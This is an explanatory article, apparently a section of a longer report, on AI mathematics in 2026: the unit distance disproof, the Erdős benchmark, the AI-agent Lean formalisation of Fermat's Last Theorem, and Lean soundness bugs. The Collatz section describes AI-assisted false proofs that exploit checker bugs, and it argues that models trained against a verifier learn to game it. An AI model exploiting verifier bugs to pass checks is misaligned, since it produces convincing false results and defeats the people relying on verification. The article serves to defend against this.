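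This form of checking takes little effort, but it covers a small part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not an object. A search for an object also never ends if the object doesn't exist. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, has a separate collection of open problems that ask for an object, and estimates that between 10 and 40 per cent of them have no solution of the required form. In July 2026 it removed two because their scoring programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

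### The unit distance conjecture

The best-known Erdős problem that AI solved in this period concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A scorer could not have settled it, because the problem is about what happens as n grows without limit. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n, because a typical point has four neighbours at distance 1.

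Finer grids give more pairs at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/5, a point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1. Four are five steps away along an axis, and eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². With spacing 1/65 it has 36. Erdős used such grids in 1946 to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly faster than linear growth. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3), well above what the grids achieve.

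On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain the construction in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). We can treat the points of a grid as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The step of three and four in the finer grid is then (3 + 4i)/5, a number of length 1. The proof takes its points from larger number systems, called algebraic number fields, that contain many more elements of length 1. The size of a field depends on a whole number f. Alon and colleagues obtain sets with at most A^f points and at least ½B^f pairs at distance 1, where A and B do not depend on f and B is larger than A. So each of these sets, if it has n points, has at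 least ½n^s such pairs, where s = log B / log A is a fixed number above 1.

The difficulty is keeping A and B fixed, because the elements get too spread out in most sequences of ever larger fields. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s gives an infinite sequence that avoids this. Number theorists knew the theorem well, but nobody had managed to apply it to this question about points on a plane. The first gain was tiny, with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the version of Alon and colleagues. Will Sawin of Princeton then improved the exponent to 1.014.

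OpenAI says that the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics or special setup for this problem. It generated the proof in prose in a single attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the exposition. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them, including Alon, Bloom, Gowers and Sawin, wrote a companion paper with a shorter and more general one. Sawin noticed when he read the model's proof that it used many prime numbers where one would do, and Alon and colleagues call that part of the argument "unnecessarily subtle".

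The Lean formalisations came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports one of 14,831 lines that assumes two published theorems without proving them, and a separate project needed about 33,000 lines with the same two assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), one formalisation took 1.2 million lines for a proof that fills 18 pages in prose, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. As far as OpenAI has described the work, a kernel played no part in finding this proof or getting it accepted. A few experts could check the 18 pages, which relied on theorems they already trusted.

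Mathematicians could also judge the value of the counterexample. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several of the experts OpenAI consulted said a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI agreed that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new. Bloom and three colleagues quickly used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

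OpenAI tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but doesn't say how many there were or how many the model failed to solve.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Tao pointed out in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, published on 1 September 2026, is an attempt to supply the missing numbers. Bloom had criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because many of the problems were obscure. He chose 68 conjectures for the new benchmark, about a tenth of those still open, and required that a solution to any of them deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

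Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and the comparator checked the result. Bloom chose among the existing Lean statements and reviewed the new ones.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the run, but that attempt cost $405, which was over the limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch had metered it at the rates of a model that turned out to cost about half as much.

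Epoch then ran Astra again, less systematically and with larger budgets, and counted every attempt:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch spent over $220,000 across all its attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The 14 successful attempts cost roughly $4,600 in total, so about 98 per cent of the money went on failures, which nobody had to read. The failures include 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, none of which were solved. A company that published only the cheapest success for each problem could truthfully announce that its model had solved five important open problems for about $1,600.

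Adamczewski and Bloom give a lower figure of about $10,000 per solution, based on a 3 per cent success rate at $300 per attempt. Their estimate follows the benchmark's rules, which allow one attempt per conjecture, while the $44,000 also covers repeated attempts with larger budgets. Both figures are modest for a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

The scores may also understate how much mathematics the models can do, because a model could find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. The translation can be far longer than the argument, as it was for the unit distance proof. Others have since solved more of the 68, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

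The oldest of Astra's five is problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, when he was 18, and called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets in which every choice of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works, but the proof doesn't show how large n must be before a given fraction fails. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom reworked it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. He has put informal explanations of all five solutions on his site as placeholders until someone writes proper papers.

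## Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026: a known proof put into Lean in 11 days

A model working on an Erdős problem in Lean has to both find an argument and translate it, and either task can use up its budget. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only the translation, because a proof has been in print since 1995. In August 2026, agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote that proof in Lean in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. One large computer can now check it from scratch in about six hours, which should cost under $100 in rented machine time, though writing it cost far more.

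The difference exists because a kernel only applies fixed rules to one step after another, while whoever writes the proof has to pick definitions that work together, fill in the steps that experts skip, and prove every earlier result that Mathlib lacks. For Fermat's Last Theorem, most of the work was proving those earlier results.

### Checking Wiles by hand

The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For n = 2 there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 to have a proof, but mathematicians now think he was mistaken. In 1908 a prize of 100,000 gold marks was offered for a proof. According to Anthropic's announcement of the Lean proof, 621 wrong proofs appeared within a year, and people had to read them.

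Andrew Wiles presented his proof in three lectures in June 1993. Several mathematicians began checking it, and two months later one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles worked on the gap for a year, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had discarded would fill it. The repaired proof came out in May 1995 as two papers totalling 129 pages. Bailey (2026) notes in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that verifying it took months of painstaking work.

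Very few people could have done this checking. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College mathematician who questioned AlphaProof's silver medal, was a graduate student in 1993. He went to the first lecture, found it incomprehensible and skipped the other two.

The proof is by contradiction. Only the exponent 4 and odd prime exponents p need to be considered, because a solution for any larger exponent gives a solution for one of these. For example, a solution for 15 gives one for 5, since a¹⁵ is the fifth power of a³. A solution for p would give the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), known as the Frey curve. Wiles proved that a large class of curves, including this one, are modular. Roughly, this means that the numbers of solutions to the curve's equation modulo each prime match the coefficients of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. A theorem of Ken Ribet then implies that the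 Frey curve must also correspond to a very simple kind of modular form, called level 2. No suitable form of that kind exists, so the solution cannot exist either. Ribet's theorem applies only if the curve meets a further condition, and proving that it does takes deep work by Barry Mazur.

### Buzzard's project

Since 2024 Buzzard has led a project to formalise a proof of the theorem, with £1 million over five years from EPSRC, a British research council. He promised only to reduce the theorem, within the five years, to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s, which Lean would assume for the time being. Even so, the plan for the first phase was 86 pages long.

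The project follows a more recent proof than Wiles's. Lean's description of it emphasizes that the definitions are meant for Mathlib, where other number theorists can use them. The work is slow. According to a summary of New Scientist's *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*, Antoine Chambert-Loir of Université Paris Cité found an error while translating some of the older mathematics for the project, and it was soon repaired.

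In April 2026 Buzzard gave a talk about the project, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, and said autoformalisation might help "further along the line". Anthropic's agents started work four months later.

### Eleven days in August

The account of the run comes from Anthropic. Buzzard could test the finished code in his review, but he couldn't use it to confirm how long the work took, how many tokens it used or how little humans contributed.

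The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory of Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng, the agents also duplicated one another's work. Anthropic then moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform Peng's group had built for formalising mathematics.

Prove2Me stores a project as a graph of theorem statements called cards. The top card here was Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent can prove a card by assuming several simpler statements, which become new cards below it. For example, it might prove the theorem by assuming that the Frey curve is modular and that Ribet's result applies to it. Lean checks that the assumed statements imply the one above, and other agents start on the new cards. A card counts as proved once its own proof has passed and every card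 below it is proved. An agent with no memory of earlier work can see from the graph what is still open.

The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files. Checking a proof requires only the statements it relies on, which saves a lot of compiling. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for existing results instead of proving them again.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that only the platform changed between failure and success. Anthropic's account doesn't support a claim that strong. The successful run also used new software for coordinating the agents, and it started with material from the failed attempts. That material supplied about 7 per cent of the final lines other than boilerplate, or roughly 700,000 lines, which is more than the whole Kepler formalisation.

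The run began in the early hours of 7 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They often overestimated how long things would take. On the morning of day 5, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. They completed the last open task at 10 p.m. on 17 August and proved Fermat's Last Theorem itself within a minute. By then, dozens of agents had written 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511.

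People wrote no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. Their only other input was encouragement and occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents drew on a lot of earlier human work. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which is 154 pages long. They took the opening reduction from Buzzard's plan and adapted 106 files from his project and an earlier formalisation of special cases. According to Buzzard, the new argument works only for primes from 17 upwards, and the earlier formalisation covers the smaller ones.

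The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last morning one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had argued about only in general terms. The review didn't affect the correctness of the result, because the kernel would not have let a false lemma into the proof. But the kernel can't detect that a lemma is false, so the review saved time that agents could have spent trying to prove it, possibly days.

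### Checking the finished proof

When the top card closed, someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised. An agent replied that it was proved on the platform "pending the independent re-check". The caution was justified because Prove2Me checks each card separately. If the proof of card A assumed card B and the proof of B assumed A, both proofs could pass without establishing either statement.

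The next morning the team recompiled every card outside the platform, and a day later it built the whole tree as one Lean project. The build fails if the theorem depends on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond the usual three. The comparator then confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The independent checker nanoda, modified slightly for speed, also accepted the proof.

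Buzzard compiled the code himself, ran the comparator, and reports in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that "it checks out". According to The Next Web, he also looked for cheating by having an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the hundred or so lines it found, which only defined a convenient tactic.

Together these checks are strong evidence that the theorem is proved. The formal statement is short enough for anyone to read, so it is very unlikely to differ from the actual theorem. But the result hardly changed what mathematicians believe, since Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure that the proof was sound. He says we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the formalisation, and that it matters because it shows what autoformalisation can now do.

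### What it cost

Anthropic says the run produced about six billion output tokens, the fragments of words that a language model writes. The run used an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, for which it charges $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the output would cost about $300,000, or about $10 for each theorem in the final proof.

The true cost could be higher or lower than $300,000. Running a model costs its developer less than the list price. But the $300,000 leaves out input tokens, which agents use heavily because they keep rereading statements and error messages. It also excludes the failed attempts, the computers that ran Lean, the team's salaries and the development of Prove2Me.

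Six billion tokens for 13 million lines is about 460 tokens a line, many times more than a line of code normally contains. Most of the tokens must therefore have gone to planning, reviewing and failed drafts rather than the final proof.

The comparison with Buzzard's £1 million is poor because his grant also pays for contributions to Mathlib and for a document that helps people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's agents proved more of the theorem than he had promised, but they did not contribute to Mathlib or produce such a document.

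### Thirteen million lines against 129 pages

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal one, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed an early proof-checking language. A factor of about four was once typical for formalisations written by hand. Assuming 45 lines to a printed page, Wiles's 129 pages come to about 5,800 lines, so 13 million lines of Lean give a factor of more than 2,200.

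This is not a fair ratio, because the 129 pages rely on many theorems they cite without proving. The papers in Anthropic's reference list for the main steps, including the original two, total 470 pages, and there are also two books. Those works cite others, and Buzzard estimates that the agents formalised thousands of pages of literature.

The Lean line count also needs correcting, because about 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are boilerplate that a program generated. If we guess that the literature runs to 3,000 pages, the remaining 10.5 million lines give a factor of about 80. That is still high, partly because about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of others. The count leaves out Mathlib, which the proof also uses.

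The ratio also depends on what the formaliser takes for granted, which is largely why formalisations of the unit distance proof range from about 15,000 lines to 1.2 million.

### Other formalisations of known proofs

A few years ago, work on this scale took large groups of specialists. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers took about eighteen months to formalise a theorem of the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze. The Kepler project took 20 work-years.

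In early 2026 the company Math, Inc. used its agent Gauss to formalise the solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, for which Maryna Viazovska had won a Fields Medal. According to Live Science's *AI just verified a proof*, mathematicians wrote the detailed plan and settled the main concepts, and Gauss filled in the missing proofs. This took days instead of the months that the people involved had expected. The 24-dimensional case followed soon afterwards. Another company, Axiom, has formalised the theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart.

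A Lean formalisation of a 1982 theorem by Richard Hamilton came out in the same month as the Fermat run. Hamilton proved that a finite three-dimensional space without edges and with positive Ricci curvature (an average of how it curves in different directions) is either a three-dimensional sphere or a space made by identifying points of one. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) reports 1,945,081 lines of Lean, about 57,000 of them in a directory of code from other projects, but gives no total time.

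The three mathematicians had a larger part in the work than Anthropic's staff did. They chose the definitions, the statement and the proof route, which differs from Hamilton's because his would have needed more theory about how the curvature evolves over long periods. AI agents searched for proofs, and "refuter" agents tried to show that a proposed lemma was false or empty before anyone tried to prove it. Chow and colleagues then audited the main statements themselves, because a kernel can't detect an assumption that already contains the conclusion.

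We can't infer a steady rate of improvement from these cases because the theorems differ in difficulty and later projects had a larger Mathlib to start from. Fermat's Last Theorem was also a favourable target in one respect, since mathematicians had spent three decades explaining its proof. A new, badly written paper might be much harder to formalise even if it were shorter.

Smaller projects no longer need an AI company's budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. According to Superinteressante's *Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat*, Buzzard told Nature that the Fermat result would have been fantasy two years earlier.

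### Can anyone reuse the code?

Buzzard thinks code written by AI is now robust enough to build on, and points out that the Fermat proof has many layers, each resting on the ones below. This shows that the agents could build on their own work, but other people will find it harder to build on that work.

One obstacle is that the intermediate theorems are narrower than their names suggest. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular curve through its geometry, for instance by the existence of a certain map onto it. The Lean code requires only that the counts of solutions match the coefficients of a modular form. Mathematicians know the two definitions are equivalent, but Asher found no proof of this in the code. A number theorist who wanted the map would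 have to formalise that proof first.

Asher found no mathematical error in the places he compared. The differences don't invalidate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean has checked that these narrower results are enough to prove it. They matter only to someone who wants the general theorems of Mazur or Ribet, and Anthropic's documentation warns against citing the code as a formalisation of those theorems.

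The code is also hard to read and maintain. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the proof out of Mathlib, and Claude gave a long list of problems. The files have no comments. More than 900 of them exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs. A library that others build on has to keep up with new versions, though the theorem can be trusted without the upgrade because the old version still passes.

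Untidy code may matter less than it used to, because agents that can write a proof for $10 can presumably also repair one. This argument works for maintenance but less well for definitions, because a badly chosen definition affects everything built on it. Shum (2026), in *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, describes a case from an AI-assisted formalisation of his probability textbook. In Lean, a function must return a value for every input, so even a distribution that has no mean gets a number as its "mean". The first version of one example compiled even though it used the mean and variance without requiring them to exist, and Shum's project had to rewrite it. He concludes that people still have to judge whether a formal statement has the right content.

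Human reviewers make such judgements for Mathlib, and they are already overloaded. The Next Web reports around 3,000 proposed additions, more than 600 of them actively waiting for review. In the same article, Buzzard, who helps maintain the library, says that Mathlib doesn't currently accept reviews by AI, and that reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of it is poor. Claude suggested that people could rewrite the useful parts for Mathlib, using the agents' files as a reference. These parts include modular curves and Galois representations, which number theorists use constantly.

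Buzzard is continuing his project. He still owes his funders the contributions to Mathlib and the guide to the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write a guide.

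## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, July 2026: errors in the checker

Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. About three weeks later, the agents finished the Fermat proof, and the same two programs accepted it.

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. To disprove the conjecture, someone would have to show that some number never reaches 1, because its sequence either enters a loop that does not include 1 or grows for ever. Nobody knows of such a number.

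On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who had helped to write a proof checker called Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a soundness bug that made Lean's kernel accept a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that has no valid proof. Anything follows from a false statement, so anyone who gets a proof of False past the kernel can prove the Collatz conjecture, its negation, and that 1 equals 2.

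*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas, describes Kumar's disproof as a cheeky way to launch his company. He wasn't trying to fool mathematicians for long, and anyone who reviewed the code, including Claude, could find the cheat.

### Two bugs in one proof

The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of the bug, which involved types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a user can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This type is called nested because a tree contains a list of trees. For a nested type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If the definition had a parameter that it never used, the parameter did not appear in the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the user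 had supplied for it.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator makes the missing check before the code reaches the kernel. Triggering it required a program written to bypass the elaborator. The bug was a programming error in the kernel, not a contradiction in Lean's logical rules.

On 28 July, after the bug had been publicly visible for three days, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of False and reported it. Working from this short proof, the developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

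The comparator did not stop the disproof because it passes the finished proof to the official kernel, which had the bug. Nanoda should have stopped it, since it checks the expression that Lean's kernel ignored. But Kumar used a version about a week old, with a separate bug that made it skip a check on a type name, so it wrongly accepted that expression in his proof. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof on the day it appeared. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

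Someone fixed the second bug just as Kumar's proof exploited it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at once because models had recently become strong enough to find them.

### More bugs in the same summer

Bugs of this kind used to be rare in Lean. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. Isabelle and many other proof assistants, by contrast, have had soundness bugs, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case.

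AI models then began to look for such bugs. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found several proofs of False in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, but none in Lean's official kernel. That was weaker evidence of Lean's soundness than it seemed. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. Proofs checked through the comparator were not affected.

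The developers kept looking for soundness bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), for the 10 August release, lists five definite ones, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two could get past the comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. Five weeks later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) added three more, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models.

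That makes eight such errors in under two months, compared with none in the whole life of Lean 3. Lean 4 has a different kernel, so some of the increase may come from new code. But nobody had searched the old kernel with models like these, and how many errors are known depends partly on how hard people have looked.

The Collatz bug and Selsam's three affected the other checkers in different ways:

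| Fault in Lean's official kernel | Release with the fix | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored what the user put in an unused parameter (Collatz) | 28 July | lean4lean had the same fault, but the current nanoda did not |
| Gave answers about whether two expressions were equal that could depend on earlier questions | 14 September | nanoda rejects both known exploits |
| Skipped a safeguard when it could not classify an expression | 14 September | nanoda had the same fault, but lean4lean probably did not |
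| Let a 32-bit memory counter overflow, which corrupted stored data | 14 September | Checkers that don't run on Lean's runtime were safe |

Nanoda would have missed the third fault and lean4lean the first. Running the official kernel with current versions of both would have exposed every exploit in the table, if the developers are right about lean4lean. Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because its code for these types was ported from the official kernel. A checker written in another programming language is therefore independent only where its authors worked out the rules separately.

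### Why a trained system finds what users don't

Mathematicians could use Lean for years without encountering any of these bugs, because they all require input that nobody would write while formalising a theorem. Mathematicians also want to know whether the theorem is true, so they would investigate if Lean accepted something absurd.

A model that learns from a checker's verdicts has neither of these protections. A legitimate technique earns a reward on some statements, whereas an exploit earns one on every statement, including false ones, so an exploit is the most rewarding method the model can find. The model can also make far more attempts than people do. Rerunning the same kernel doesn't help, because a kernel bug gives the same wrong answer every time, whereas a human referee's errors vary from one reading to the next.

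Max, who has used and studied formal methods for about eight years, argues in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* that training of this kind consistently produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately or found some because a model was cheating in training. The September release notes attribute the discovery of the three to adversarial testing, which is a deliberate search, and nobody has published evidence that cheating led to any of them. If it did, OpenAI would have a model that had learned to produce convincing false proofs by training against the checker.

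The risk was foreseeable. In May 2025 Rute asked on the Lean forum for a tool that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs, proofs submitted for a bounty, and libraries too large to read. He wanted Lean's developers to treat any way of bypassing the tool as seriously as a kernel bug.

### Fermat's Last Theorem by string slicing

Soon after Anthropic announced its Fermat proof, the security company Trail of Bits produced a much shorter one that Lean also marked as correct. The company found the trick behind it with GPT-5.6 while testing a new method of code review. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* states that the trick did not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel.

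Lean can evaluate an expression in two ways. The kernel can compute it from the logical definition, which is slow, or a tactic called `native_decide` can compile the definition into machine code, run it, and accept the result without checking it. The two methods should always agree, but they disagreed on a function that extracts part of a string. Given an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original string. Together, these results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction.

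Lean's developers fixed the memory error in the compiled code about three hours after the report, and the remaining disagreement five days later. Even before the fix, users could protect themselves by checking a theorem's axioms, because `native_decide` adds an axiom to account for its reliance on the compiler. When Trail of Bits listed the axioms behind its Fermat proof, the list contained the three standard ones and a fourth that named `native_decide`. Anthropic's build would have failed on the fourth, so its 13 million lines could not contain this trick.

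### Layers of checking

A proof's axiom list shows any leftover `sorry` or use of `native_decide`. It does not reveal that a proof exploits a kernel bug, such as the Collatz one, because doing so requires no unusual axiom.

Another safeguard is to check an exported proof instead of the source code. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to add notation and automation, but an attacker can use them to change what the word `theorem` does. The comparator runs such code in a sandbox and exports only the finished definitions and proofs, as plain data that a kernel reads in a fresh process. This protects against Hulin's bug and anything else that depends on tampering with a running copy of Lean. But it still depends on the sandbox, and the kernel that reads the data can have bugs, as in the Collatz case.

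The third layer is therefore to use more kernels. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares Lean checkers, listed 36 entries, which it ran on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. By its figures, nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The coding agent Claude Code wrote one of the nine from start to finish, in a new programming language. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes that kernel as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but also reports that it accepted two invalid proofs. The 36 entries are not all independent, since several are versions of one program in different languages.

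The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck the arena's copy of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest entry takes about a minute. Because rechecking is so quick, Lean FRO plans to make it routine. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, it promises to include the comparator with Lean and to add a command that rechecks a project with every kernel that Lean ships.

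### Checkers with a proof of their own

Two of the arena's entries, con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust, come with a proof that the checker is correct. Kumar's Candle has such a proof for the logic of HOL Light, one of the proof assistants behind the Kepler proof. Neither con-leche nor con-ron accepted any of the arena's invalid proofs. They declined to judge three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. When a checker declines, the user has to rely on other checkers for that proof, which is inconvenient but safe. Both are also faster than the official kernel on Mathlib, with con-leche taking about 17 minutes and con-ron about 10.

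The value of a correctness proof depends on how much of the program it covers. Lean4lean's author, Mario Carneiro, also designed it to be proved correct in Lean, and he and others had proved parts of it correct. Nested types were among the last parts left to formalise, and Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug in its handling of them.

The proof also needs a description of the rules the checker should follow. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean's extension programs for the Mathlib Initiative, points out that Lean's rules have so far been, in effect, "whatever the kernel accepts". Whoever verifies a checker has to write the rules down, and people then have to judge whether they are the right ones. This is the statement mismatch problem again, but people have to solve it only once for all of mathematics instead of once for each theorem.

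Even a checker that follows its rules perfectly can accept a proof of a false statement if the rules allow a contradiction. Carneiro's earlier work showed that Lean's rules are consistent if standard set theory, with added assumptions that certain very large infinite sets exist, is consistent. Most mathematicians are comfortable with that condition. A proof inside Lean can't remove it, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

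A checker also depends on the software it runs on. The overflowing memory counter in the table was a fault in the runtime, the software underneath every Lean program. It could in principle affect a checker written in Lean even if the checker's logic had been verified, but not con-ron, which is written in Rust. The September release also cannot be built with old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Using checkers written in different languages and running on different machines reduces this risk, so a verified checker is best used alongside the others.

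### Could a false proof last two days?

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether these checks will be enough. Max wins if, within a year of their essay, someone posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes the comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on the community forum, and they take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max thinks Kumar's disproof does not count because reviewers could tell it was flawed.

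Thomas bets against this, although he expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them. He reasons that a false proof has to look normal however it is inspected, and exploits tend to be brittle. For instance, the malformed type in the Collatz disproof fails when written out as ordinary Lean code, and programmers can automate that test for every definition in a project. They can also search for the few commands that let a file interfere with Lean, which is roughly what Buzzard had an agent do with the Fermat code.

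Max draws his answer from his work in security, where attackers have got through by routes that nobody had thought to guard, including the physics of memory chips. The length of some proofs also supports his view. Thomas is confident that people can audit a short proof by hand, but he concedes that an exploit buried in a very large one is "a completely different story", and language models can now write 100 million lines.

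## OpenAI's proof releases of 2026, with and without Lean

A mathematician has to read all of a proof in prose, but for a Lean proof only has to read the formal statement and trust the checker. In February 2026 OpenAI published ten proof attempts in prose. In August it published ten results, each with a Lean proof, and in October 722 manuscripts, about 42 per cent of them with Lean proofs. The releases aren't a controlled experiment, because the model improved and the problems changed between them. But the same company published all three, so we can compare the work that each left to other people.

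### First Proof, February: ten attempts in prose

The February problems came from *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), in which eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research. Each question had an unpublished proof of roughly five pages. The team posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. This design avoids most of the trouble with the Erdős list, where many problems listed as open turned out to have published answers. The team did not set up a grading scheme and noted that only a human expert could assess the proofs.

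OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions while the model was still in training, and published its attempts on 14 February. On 20 February, it said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several of the other four were still under review, so after six days of expert attention it was still unclear how many of the ten short proofs were correct.

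Staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

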